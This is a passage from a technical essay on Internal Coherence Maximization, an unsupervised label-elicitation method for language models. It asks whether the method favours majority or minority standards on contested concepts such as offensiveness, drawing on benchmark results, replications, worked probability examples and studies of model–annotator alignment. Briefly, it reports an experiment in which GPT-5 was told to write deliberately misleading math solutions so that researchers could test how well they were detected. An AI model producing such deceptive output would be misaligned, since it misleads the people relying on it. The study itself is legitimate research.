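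In a dataset with thousands of comments, the clear cases and the model's general leanings presumably matter more than the random starting labels. Wen and colleagues tried starting ICM with entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and accuracy fell only moderately. But those questions have right answers, so the search may have had one strong pattern to return to, while a contested concept can have two. A test of ICM on toxicity would therefore need several random starts, to check whether the final labels follow the same camp's standard each time.

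### When every item gets the same label

Labeling every comment "not toxic" is also perfectly consistent. With only four comments, that label would stand out on "You're an idiot". But if several hundred comments are all labeled "False", the base model can predict the next "False" from the pattern alone. If it predicted each "False" with 95% confidence, while a sensible labeling averaged 80%, the uniform labeling would score about 9 points more per comment.

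The contradiction count is meant to stop the search from giving every item the same label. On the Alpaca benchmark, ICM judged which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Each pair appears twice, once with the claim that A is better than B and once with the reverse. These claims can't both be true, so labeling everything "True" creates a contradiction for every pair. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency checks, the search almost always ended with the same label on every Alpaca item, but this rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

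Toxicity labels for single comments lack these built-in contradictions, because one comment's label doesn't logically constrain another's. I(D) is therefore zero for every possible labeling, and the repair step has nothing to repair. It's unclear whether results on toxicity would resemble those on Alpaca or those on TruthfulQA.

A developer could restore the contradictions by asking which of two comments is more toxic. That produces a ranking, but someone still has to decide where "toxic" begins. Strict and lenient annotators might agree on the whole ranking and disagree only about that cutoff.

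Uniform labels could also be mistaken for majority-view collapse. In the ten-tweet example from the previous section, labeling every tweet "not offensive" matches the three lenient annotators on eight tweets and the two strict ones on four. An analyst who only counted matches would conclude that ICM had reproduced the lenient annotators' view, although the labels follow no standard for offensiveness. The analyst could catch this mistake by comparing ICM's labels with a baseline that labels every tweet "not offensive".

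Consistency rules can also bring in human judgments unnoticed. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the TruthfulQA rule used the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if the key marked them the same way, and opposite labels if it marked them differently. One obviously false answer could therefore settle the labels of the others, so part of ICM's high accuracy on TruthfulQA may come from this leak. A developer who grouped toxicity data by majority label would likewise feed the majority's judgments into a search that is supposed to work without them.

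### Larger datasets

The procedure so far labels one item at a time and requires all the labeled items to fit into the text the model can read at once. For the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, whose training examples could be thousands of words long, Wen and colleagues used a variant that trains the model further on the labels (fine-tuning) instead of showing it a long list of examples.

The base model first labels every item. Where labels contradict each other, the algorithm keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to fit it. It then divides the items into several parts, keeping logically related items together. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. After resolving contradictions in the new labels the same way, it merges the labels, trains the model on them and repeats the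 cycle.

This variant has no random starting labels, no temperature and no test that rejects a change. Every close call becomes a full label in the first pass, before the model has seen any other labels. If the base model leans slightly lenient on most jokes about violence, the first set of labels will be lenient on most of them, and the copies trained on that set will probably be more lenient still. The original search could end up with the strict standard if its random starting labels happened to favor it, but chance has less influence on this variant. Wen and colleagues don't report comparing the two versions on a contested concept.

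### A preference the search could not find

In the poem test, ICM failed to recover the preference for poems that mention the sun. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the poems, then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which poem in each pair was better, without telling it about the preference.

The sun labeling may have a high score despite the failure. A model given a hundred examples in which the sun poem always wins might well learn the rule, and each label would then be easy to predict from the others. But the model can't infer that rule from eight random labels, and every label added after them follows its own judgment of which poem is better. The search may therefore have had no way to reach the sun labeling. Starting ICM with correct sun labels and checking whether it keeps them would help show whether the score or the search was at fault.

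The wording of the task is the only information ICM has about which standard the developer intends. A commenter on the forum summary by Wen and colleagues, who had been replicating the work, called words like "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" "semantic anchors" and considered them an important factor in the results.

For "toxic", the anchor may be narrow. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for in a toxic comment, and people mentioned insults most of the time. Suppose the base model also associates the word mainly with insults, while one camp objects to comments that mock religious belief without insulting anyone. ICM could miss that camp's standard even if the camp were large. The camp's size would matter only to the extent that it had shaped what the model associates with "toxic".

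The poem test is an extreme case, however, because hardly anyone argues that poems are better for mentioning the sun. People who object to jokes about violence or religion, by contrast, often explain their reasons in public, and base models learn from such text. A developer could also reword the claim, for example to "This comment mocks someone's religion", but would first have to learn that the camp exists and what it objects to.

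### How much of the result comes from coherence?

ICM combines several ingredients, so if its labels turned out to favor the majority, the search for coherence would be an obvious possible cause but not the only one. Shrivastava and colleagues found that simpler methods work almost as well. For each method, they measured how much it closed the accuracy gap between the untrained base model and a model given correct labels. For example, if the base model gets 50% right and correct labels raise that to 70%, a method that reaches 65% closes 75% of the gap.

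The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. These labels can't teach the model which answers are right, but they show what the task looks like and make the concept more salient. Bootstrapping goes further. The model labels some items without examples, those labels become the examples for the next batch, and so on. Combined with repairs that keep the labels logically consistent, it closed most of the gap on all three main benchmarks:

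| Share of the gap closed | Prompting with examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency repairs | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, the benchmark closest to a contested concept, a single example with a random label brought the model's accuracy within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels in the prompt. That left almost no room for the search for coherence to improve it. Part of the original gap may also come from a stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts. Removing it improved the base model's accuracy even without examples.

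Shrivastava and colleagues caution that bootstrapping can indirectly raise mutual predictability, because the model uses earlier labels when choosing each new one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* supports this by proving that a simple form of bootstrapping approximates coherence optimization when the preference for probable labels is close to neutral. Bootstrapping is therefore a poor control for the effect of coherence, and random-label prompts are a cleaner one because their labels don't depend on each other.

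Wen and colleagues found evidence that ICM's labels convey more than a general sense of the task. They introduced random errors into correct labels until the accuracy matched that of ICM's labels, then used each set as examples. ICM's labels worked substantially better, which they attribute to a closer match with the model's own understanding of the task. If that explanation is right, ICM's mistakes are not random, and its departures from human labels on a contested concept would probably follow a pattern too.

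The original results have also been hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca with settings the original team had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing would give, before ICM had labeled all 256 items. On the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak isn't practical, because finding it requires the correct labels. Other researchers told the team of similar problems.

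The cause of the drop is unknown. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes a similar instability in its Gibbs sampler, which sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but inaccurate answers to math problems. Drawing half of the samples from the original context reduced the problem. If ICM also drifts as it runs, which camp's standard it appears to adopt could depend on when the developer stops it.

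Other attempts have had mixed results. One of Wen's coauthors replicated the findings on a different base model with separate code. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a self-published article, also reports gains from a new implementation. But in *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, the programmer mychiffonn reached only 56% to 60% on 100 TruthfulQA items, using different models and omitting the consistency repairs. Researchers have since applied ICM to contested material. For example, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran it on three moral benchmarks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

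The amount of computation ICM needs makes careful comparisons harder. Each time ICM computes a score, the model has to process every labeled item again, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the work. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end chips to label 256 items with the larger Llama model, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

To attribute a majority-leaning result to coherence, a researcher would need to compare labels for the same comments from the base model alone, random-label prompts, bootstrapping and full ICM. If the model already labels all four jokes in the ten-tweet example "not offensive" with random-label prompts, then the search for coherence didn't introduce the lenient standard, and the model's existing leanings are the more likely source.

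The researcher could also skip the search and use the base model to compute U twice, once with the strict annotators' labels for every comment and once with the lenient annotators' labels. If the lenient labels scored clearly higher, that would show that the objective itself favors that camp. If the scores were about equal and ICM still returned the lenient labels from every random start, the bias would have to come from the search or from the leanings the model started with.

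## In theory, which view does coherence favor?

ICM's score does not depend on how many people agree with a label, so the best-scoring labels need not follow the majority's standard. For simple invented populations, we can calculate exactly whose standard they follow.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose three camps judge three kinds of comments, and everyone follows their own camp's standard.

| Is it offensive? | Camp X (40%) | Camp Y (35%) | Camp Z (25%) | Majority label |
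|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes about violence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (60%) |
| Mockery of religion | No | No | Yes | No (75%) |
| Swearing | No | Yes | No | No (65%) |

A model that labels these comments itself could end up with any of four results:

- *The majority label on each item.* The model flags the jokes and nothing else. No camp holds this combination of views.
- *The view of the largest camp.* The model flags nothing, as camp X would, although 60% of people object to the jokes.
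- *The view of the most predictable camp.* Real people make exceptions to their own standards. If camp Z's members make the fewest, the model may flag the jokes and the mockery, even though Z is the smallest camp.
- *A labeling by some other salient feature.* The model might flag every comment about politics, which is nobody's standard for offensiveness.

Majority-view collapse describes the first result and, more loosely, the second. If coherence favors the most predictable group rather than the largest, self-labeling could erase the majority's view.

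### Two camps and a hundred comments

In a second invented example, two camps disagree about every one of 100 comments. Camp A contains 60% of people and camp B 40%. Members of A take their camp's position on 80% of comments, and members of B take theirs on 90%.

Suppose the base model is an ideal Bayesian reasoner that assumes one person assigned all the labels. It starts with a 60% probability that this person belongs to camp A and updates that probability with each label.

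For a single comment, the probability of A's label is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The second term comes from B's members who choose A's label. So if the model labels each comment separately and always picks the more likely label, it gives all 100 comments A's label.

The mutual predictability score, by contrast, favors the minority, B. If all 100 labels follow A's line, any 99 of them leave practically no doubt that the labeler belongs to A, so the remaining label has a probability of 0.8 and the list scores 100 × ln 0.8 = −22.3. A list that follows B's line scores 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5. No mixture of the two scores higher, so B's labeling is the best possible.

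The size of a camp matters only when there are very few labels. With two comments, A's labels are slightly easier to predict from each other (75% for A, 73% for B), but with three, B's are easier (79% for A, 85% for B). With 100 comments, even a camp of one person in 100,000 would have the best-scoring labels if its members were as consistent as B's.

The majority label can differ from the largest camp's view. If A's members in the example chose A's label on only 70% of comments, the probability of that label would fall to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. B's label would then be the majority label on every comment, although 60% of people would still belong to A.

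### What the search would find

ICM may not find the best-scoring labels, because it starts from eight random ones. A new comment gets B's label only if at least five of those eight match B's, which happens in 93 of the 256 possible starts, or 36%.

A four-to-four tie favors A because A is larger and because its members depart from their camp's usual view more often. That inconsistency makes a member of A about ten times as likely as a member of B to produce such a mixed set. After a tie, the model gives the next comment A's label with 76% confidence. Random labels are inconsistent, so they resemble those of A, the less consistent camp.

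If the search labels new comments before it revises old ones, each new label strengthens the evidence for the camp the search started with. A single search therefore ends with A's labels about 64% of the time.

A developer who repeats the search and keeps the highest-scoring result will usually get B's labels instead. The chance that at least one search ends with B is 59% after two searches, 90% after five and 99% after ten. The same model and data can thus produce either camp's view, depending on how many searches the developer runs. Wen and colleagues averaged their main benchmark results over three runs, which shows typical performance but not which labels a developer would get by keeping the highest-scoring run.

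The variant that Wen and colleagues used for the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant has no random start, so it should return A's labels every time.

### What the example leaves out

A real base model can explain a list of labels in many more than two ways. If it recognizes a political pattern that predicts 95% of the labels in some list, that list will score higher than either camp's labels. A list with the same label on every comment will too, unless something in the score rules it out. People who never object to anything are extremely predictable, and many of Kumar and colleagues' participants would not have removed a single comment.

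Using the 80% and 90% figures also means treating every exception as random. But A's members might all excuse jokes about referees and condemn jokes about nurses, and a model that learned this pattern could predict A's labels very well. A camp with a complicated standard therefore isn't necessarily less predictable. How well the model can predict a camp's labels depends partly on how much the camp's members have written about their reasons.

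The camps agree about many comments. In the earlier ten-tweet example, they disagreed about four. At that rate, an average of only about three of ICM's eight random labels would fall on contested comments, so even less evidence would determine which camp the search favored. The 60% starting figure also may not match the share of people in camp A, because it is the model's expectation about its training text.

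### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* provides a general theory of methods like ICM. It defines the coherence χ of a list of labels as

χ = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

Each term is the logarithm of a label's probability given the labels before it, so by the chain rule, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole list. ICM's score instead uses each label's probability given all the others. The two scores are nearly equal when there are so many labels that adding more barely changes a prediction.

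In the two-camp example, the probability of a list that follows A's line throughout is about 0.6 × 0.8¹⁰⁰, compared with 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ for B's. Each product includes the camp's size once and its consistency a hundred times. By this measure, B's list becomes more probable than A's at four comments, one more than under ICM's score.

In the paper's own example, there is a 30% chance that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% is divided equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries (35% against 30% in both cases). Mayonnaise on both is still the most coherent pair of answers, because anyone who puts mayonnaise on one also puts it on the other.

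Coherence also measures how well a list compresses, so maximizing it means choosing the list with the shortest description. An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable lists and long ones for improbable lists, and the number of bits a list needs is −χ, rounded up. A hundred coin flips need 100 bits. A's list needs 33 bits, of which about 0.7 identify the camp and 0.32 go to each label. B's list needs only 17, because although identifying the smaller camp takes 1.3 bits, each label takes only 0.15.

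This compression erases one of the camps only if the method searches for the single best list. If a developer instead draws many complete lists at random in proportion to their probability, about 60% will resemble the work of a member of A and 40% the work of a member of B, each with that camp's usual share of exceptions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* proves that, for an ideal model, simple bootstrapping produces lists in exactly this proportion if it draws each label at random according to its probability.

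However, this balance holds only at the neutral setting, β = 1. At β = 1.1, which raises the probabilities to the power 1.1 before drawing, about 80% of the lists would resemble B's, because even a small preference for probable lists builds up over 100 comments. These are long-run shares, but a sampler that changes one label at a time could stay with one camp for a very long time. The paper acknowledges that such samplers can be slow when the distribution has several separate peaks.

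Real language models also satisfy the chain rule only approximately, partly because their predictions change with the order of the examples. The paper leaves open how large this error is, but argues that its algorithms still make sense when the chain rule doesn't hold exactly.

### What the optimality theorem covers

The theory's main result, Theorem 5.5, might seem to justify trusting the most coherent labels. It applies to a developer who has N correct labels and many unlabeled items. The developer chooses the complete list with the highest value of

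accuracy on the N labels − √((−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

P is the probability that a "prior", here a pretrained model, assigns to the list, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The second part penalizes long descriptions, which keeps the developer from choosing a list that fits the N labels perfectly but follows no pattern elsewhere.

With L = log₂(1/δ) and small correction terms left out, the theorem's proof gives this lower bound with probability 1 − δ:

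accuracy ≥ E[accuracy of a random key] − √(2L/N) + √(2/(N·L)) × E[log₂ P]

A "key" is a full set of true answers drawn from the process that generated the data, and E means the average over such keys. (The printed theorem has the opposite sign on an entropy term, which doesn't involve the prior.) Only the last average depends on the prior. It is highest when the prior matches the process that generated the data, and the paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available match.

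The paper acknowledges that the theorem concerns a worst-case lower bound, and that a method with the best lower bound may still do worse than others on typical problems. It reports no experiment that compares coherence with other penalties.

The theorem also requires L to be much larger than the number of bits in a typical key. In the two-camp example, one person's labels take about 63 bits on average, so δ would have to be far smaller than one in nine quintillion, and a developer would rarely need a guarantee that strict.

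ICM has no correct labels, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The paper argues that pretraining has already supplied the supervision, because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives low probability to lists that contradict that text. But the paper only conjectures that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to the full procedure, and it supports this with an informal argument. The conjecture requires the number of unlabeled items to be proportional to the amount of relevant training data.

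### Accuracy in a divided population

The theorem depends on a particular definition of accuracy:

accuracy = Pr[the list's answer to a random item matches a random key's answer]

In school math, everyone has the same answer key, so this is ordinary accuracy. When people disagree, each person has their own key, and accuracy becomes the chance that the list agrees with a random person about a random item. Each item's contribution depends only on its own label, so the best list gives every item its most common answer. When there are two options, this is the majority label.

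By this measure, A's list in the two-camp example is 52% accurate and B's is 48% accurate, even though B's is the most coherent list and is far more coherent than A's. The theorem holds, but its guarantee is useless here. Two random people agree about 50% of the time, so the lower bound starts at about 50% and the remaining terms only reduce it.

Real labels can restore the majority's view. Suppose the developer collects labels from randomly chosen people and applies the full procedure with δ at one in a thousand. A's list fits those labels better than B's by four percentage points on average, but has the larger penalty. The penalty shrinks as labels accumulate, and A's list overtakes B's at about 1,400 labels, or 14 per comment. That is more labeling than many annotation projects do, and self-labeling is meant to avoid such work.

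*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that conspiracy theories score badly when a method looks for the most coherent view, because a pretrained model has learned too many facts that contradict them. The true answers don't have to be the likeliest on every question, but as a whole they must be more probable than the model's average set of answers. Otherwise, according to the paper, the method may settle on a view that is coherent but false.

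An experiment in the paper illustrates why truth has an advantage. GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to hard math problems. A much smaller model, judging each solution separately, gave the misleading ones higher probabilities. But the honest solutions were more helpful to it for predicting other solutions on the same topic. According to the paper, a false argument must leave out true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with related material. GPT-5 was asked to write the misleading solutions, so the result may not extend to mistakes or deception that arise naturally.

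This defense is much weaker for offensiveness. Someone can find the Fox News tweet offensive or harmless without ignoring any fact about it. If neither camp's labels conflict with what the model learned about the world, the facts can't determine which view scores higher. The paper describes coherence optimization as a model of moral reflection and points out that people recognized slavery was wrong partly by seeing that it conflicted with principles of human rights. Some disagreements about offensiveness may also rest on inconsistencies that reflection would expose, but the theory doesn't imply that all of them do, and the paper leaves open whether its method has a unique end point.

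### Blending views or choosing one

Coherence might combine competing views instead of favoring one. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a small number of "personas" explains much of the variation in opinion and style online, and current models tend to answer in whichever persona is most common for the context. Switching between personas lengthens the description of a model's behavior, so maximizing coherence should discourage switching. The stated hope is that this will lead a model to integrate the information and opinions of all its personas.

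In the paper's own test, one style largely took over from the other. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 12 scientific prompts and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The model then rewrote its answers for 2,048 rounds, each time in light of its other answers. The scientific answers moved toward the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed. By the end, the model's answer about photosynthesis praised the "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

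Twelve answers adopted the style of four, so the more common style didn't win. The researchers call this case lightly cherry-picked and report that two other setups showed the same tendency less consistently. The experiment also measured style, not opinion. Still, it comes closer than anything else in the paper to directly showing which persona coherence favors, and the result fits the two-camp calculation better than the idea that coherence favors the majority.

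The paper also warns against optimizing too much for coherence. After many rounds, some answers became unnatural to human readers but still scored well on automated benchmarks. It suggests stopping earlier, using fewer items or letting the sampler accept less probable answers more often. In the two-camp example, using fewer items would change the result, because A's list is more probable when there are three comments or fewer. But the paper assumes that developers can find the right setting by checking the quality of the results. With a contested concept, they would first have to decide whose judgment of quality to use.

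### When majority labels contradict each other

In the cases so far, the majority's labels were consistent, and coherence merely preferred a different list of labels. Sometimes, though, the majority's labels contradict one another. List and Pettit (2002) demonstrate this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a court of three judges, but it can also happen with a moderation rule. Suppose the rule is to remove a comment if and only if it targets people and is meant to be hostile. Three annotators apply this rule to the Fox News tweet.

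| | Targets people? | Hostile? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No, it is a joke | No |
| Annotator 3 | No, it targets a company | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator follows the rule, but the majority's answers break it, so no annotator gives that combination of answers. If the base model's probabilities matched these three annotators' answers, it would give the majority's list a probability of zero and each annotator's list a probability of one third. Any method that requires coherent answers must therefore depart from the majority on at least one question.

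List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns individual judgments into collective ones and meets three conditions:

- It accepts every combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
- It treats all people equally.
- It decides each claim only by what people think of that claim, and by the same rule for all claims.

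No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments. ICM is not strictly such a procedure, since it doesn't take anyone's judgments as direct input. But it clearly doesn't meet the last condition, because its label for one item depends on the labels of the others. A method that rewards coherence between items can't always follow the majority on each item.

One common solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Here, that means removing the tweet against the wishes of two of the three annotators. List and Pettit also describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority accepts each of the three premises, so the group should accept the sacrifice, although all three employees reject it. A consistent set of labels can therefore contain a verdict that no annotator supports.

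ICM's pairwise consistency check would not detect the contradiction in the table, because any two of the majority's answers are compatible. *Paradoxes*, an introductory web page on judgment aggregation, explains that majorities can become inconsistent when three or more claims conflict together but any smaller group of them is consistent. Two contradictory claims can't both win a majority among consistent people, because at least one person would have to accept both, so the pairwise check detects only contradictions that such a majority never produces. The base model may still give the answer "do not remove" a low probability after two answers of "yes", and the mutual predictability score would then penalize the contradiction.

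Comparisons can fail in the same way. Suppose three annotators rank an insult, mockery of religion, and a violent joke from most to least toxic. The first ranks them insult, mockery, joke; the second ranks them mockery, joke, insult; and the third ranks them joke, insult, mockery. Two of the three place the insult above the mockery, two place the mockery above the joke, and two place the joke above the insult. The majority's comparisons go in a circle, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. A reward model gives each text a single score, so it must contradict at least one of these majorities.

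Simple toxicity labels for separate comments can't contradict each other, so they don't have this problem. Majorities also stay consistent on connected claims in a case List and Pettit describe, where an odd number of people can be lined up so that, for every claim, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. The majority's answers are then the same as those of the person in the middle.

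Annotators who differ only in how strict they are would form such a row. But no such row exists if some people object only to violent jokes, others only to mockery of religion, some to both and some to neither.

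## Whose views does a pretrained model hold before it labels anything?

In the two-camp example, the base model started with a 60% expectation that the labeler belonged to camp A. A real model's starting expectations come from its training text and may not match the actual size of any camp. These expectations matter most when the model has few other labels to go on, as in the first pass of the ICM variant used in training the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant.

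### Three meanings of "majority"

The most common view in the training text can differ from the most common view in a population, and both can differ from the answer a model gives when the prompt doesn't specify whose view to give. Suppose 60 of 100 people consider jokes about violence harmless and 40 find them offensive. People who see no harm in a joke have little reason to write about it, so each of them writes one post, while each objector writes three. The training text then contains 120 posts that call such jokes offensive and only 60 that call them harmless, even though most people consider them harmless.

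A model trained on these posts could still give either answer, because a base model predicts what is likely to come next in a particular kind of document. Its answer is more likely to match the lenient posts if the question looks like part of a comedy forum, and the strict posts if it looks like part of a moderator's checklist.

Real training text has similar imbalances. Mahbub and colleagues warn that it may poorly represent regions with little internet presence, and so underrepresent even some majority opinions there. Language adds to the problem. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested an Anthropic assistant whose pretraining text was mostly English. When they translated survey questions into Russian, its answers still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion.

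Developers also filter the text. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang et al., 2023) cites earlier research showing that block lists and toxicity filters can marginalize minority voices. For example, a block list of slurs would presumably also remove posts by people who quote a slur to object to it, so such filters may discard some of the text in which people argue about what is offensive.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that base models' answers also depend on the order of the options and the letters attached to them. How researchers extract an answer can matter even more. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), a version of Claude 3.5 scored 66.2 on opinion alignment when the researchers used paraphrases of the questions, and 89.3 when the model stated the percentages itself.

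### How to measure the distance between a model and a group

Most of these studies ask the model a multiple-choice question and compare the probability it gives each option with the share of people who chose that option. On a rating scale, the comparison should account for the order of the options, because "slightly offensive" is closer to "not offensive" than "very offensive" is. The earth mover's distance does this by measuring how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other.

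*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports how four men, four women and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated a profane Reddit comment about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. The model's prompt didn't mention any demographic group.

| Rating | Llama | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not offensive at all) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 50% | 0% |
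| 3 | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 (very offensive) | 1% | 0% | 25% |

With K possible ratings, the distance and the similarity score s are

EMD = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k from 1 to K − 1

s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

Pₖ is the model's total probability for ratings up to k, and Qₖ is the share of people who gave those ratings. For k = 1 to 4, the model's Pₖ values are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99, and the men's Qₖ values are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The gaps add up to 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, so s = 1 − 0.97/4 = 0.76. For the women, the gaps add up to 1.45 and s is 0.64. The model is closer to the men on this comment, although both groups' ratings average 2.5.

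The score has a weakness that affects much of the evidence on base models. A model that gave each rating 20% without reading the comment would score 0.78 with the men and 0.85 with the women, beating Llama on both. It would also appear closer to the women, only because their ratings are more spread out.

### Early findings on opinions, morality and hate speech

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions, broken down by 60 demographic groups. On the same distance measure, every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were.

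The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, but the differences were slight. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.80 with people earning less than $30,000 and 0.78 with people earning $100,000 or more. The base models from both companies resembled mostly the same groups, perhaps because they trained on internet text from similar sets of writers. However, the group closest to a base model overall was also the closest on only about 56% to 62% of topics.

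OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99% probability to a single option. Its answers roughly matched the most common ones among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%. This closely resembles majority-view collapse, but the model had already gone through feedback training.

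Durmus and colleagues extended the method to 2,556 questions from international surveys. By default, their assistant's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. But its answers could still be far from American opinion on a particular question. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the assistant gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

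They also varied the amount of feedback training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, saw a shift in OpenAI's models, though not in AI21's. The training data may explain the difference. The groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models most resembled were similar to the crowdworkers OpenAI had described for a related model, while most of the feedback for the Anthropic assistant came from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census.

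Santy and colleagues studied judgments closer to toxicity and morality. Volunteers from 87 countries judged whether 300 actions were socially acceptable and whether 300 statements were hate speech. They then correlated each group's average judgments with existing dataset labels and model outputs. On both tasks, the labels and outputs usually correlated most strongly with the judgments of Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

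On social acceptability, GPT-4's ratings correlated equally well (0.74) with those of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and those of people from the Confucian group of countries. The correlation was 0.47 for both the African-Islamic and the Latin American groups, but each supplied only about 300 judgments, so their averages contain more random error. Correlation also ignores overall strictness, so it would be perfect even if a group rated every action exactly one point worse than the model did.

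### Which annotators do models resemble?

Later studies compared models with the people who label data. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the offensive comments and workplace emails in POPQUORN. On a five-point offensiveness scale, the models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' ratings. The gap also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of an annotator's age, or 0.4 points over 40 years. Gender made no significant difference. The team calls the effects small and could not identify a single default persona.

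In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) checked whether such gaps hold across datasets. They compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 annotations from five datasets on offensiveness and hate speech. The only consistent gap was that the models agreed less with Black annotators than with White annotators. The models agreed slightly more with Hispanic annotators than with White annotators in one dataset, but less in two others.

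Gender and ethnicity did very little to explain whether a model and an annotator chose the same label (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding other factors, including the text's difficulty, the annotator's strictness and the annotator's agreement with others in the same group, raised this to 0.213. The models matched strict annotators more often than lenient ones. Strictness can't easily explain the racial gap in POPQUORN, though, because Black annotators there were stricter on average than White annotators.

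These studies tested assistants, whereas ICM uses base models. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the two most directly. They tested 23 openly available models from five families, including 11 base models and their assistant-trained versions, on rating how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. The gap in s between White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for assistants. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about a third of the probability by one step on the rating scale.

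For the base models, though, most of this gap came from how the score works. There were more White annotators, so their ratings of each comment covered more of the scale, while many comments had only one Black or Asian annotator. Base models spread their probability almost evenly, so they match groups with spread-out ratings better, as they did with the women in the earlier example. When the team kept only one randomly chosen label per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The gaps also largely closed when the team compared only the model's most probable rating with the most common human rating.

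Every assistant remained closer to White than to Black annotators under both checks. The pattern was weaker on offensiveness alone, where nine of the 12 assistants were closer to White annotators and the average difference across all 12 was 0.023 in that direction. Nine also matched college graduates less well than they matched people with at most a high-school education. "White and college-educated" therefore describes the models' default on politeness better than on offensiveness.

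Most base models were closest to the oldest annotators, and most assistants were closest to the youngest. The base models' match with older annotators may be another side effect of spreading probability evenly over the five ratings. An even spread has an average of 3, which is high for comments that people mostly find mild. The base models tended to overrate offensiveness, and older annotators in POPQUORN also rated comments as more offensive than younger annotators did.

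If different models share a default, switching to another model won't correct it. Assistants from all five families were closer to White annotators than to Black annotators, which is some evidence of a shared default. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) also found that several American and Chinese models were, on average, about equally close to opinion around the world. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.86, but no model matched every country well. These comparisons don't show whether the models agree with each other about particular items, since two models could both be closer to White annotators and still call different comments offensive.

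### Are base models closer to the spread of opinion?

Mahbub and colleagues generated ICM labels with base models partly because they expected base models to preserve a greater diversity of values than assistants do. Results differ across studies comparing the two kinds of model.

| Study | Human judgments | Which models were closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | US opinion surveys | Base models |
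| Durmus and colleagues | International opinion surveys | Feedback training made little difference to whose opinions matched |
| Hu and colleagues | 20 datasets of opinions, choices and judgments | Large assistants overall, base models on the most divisive questions |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Ratings of comments, emails and tweets | Assistants |

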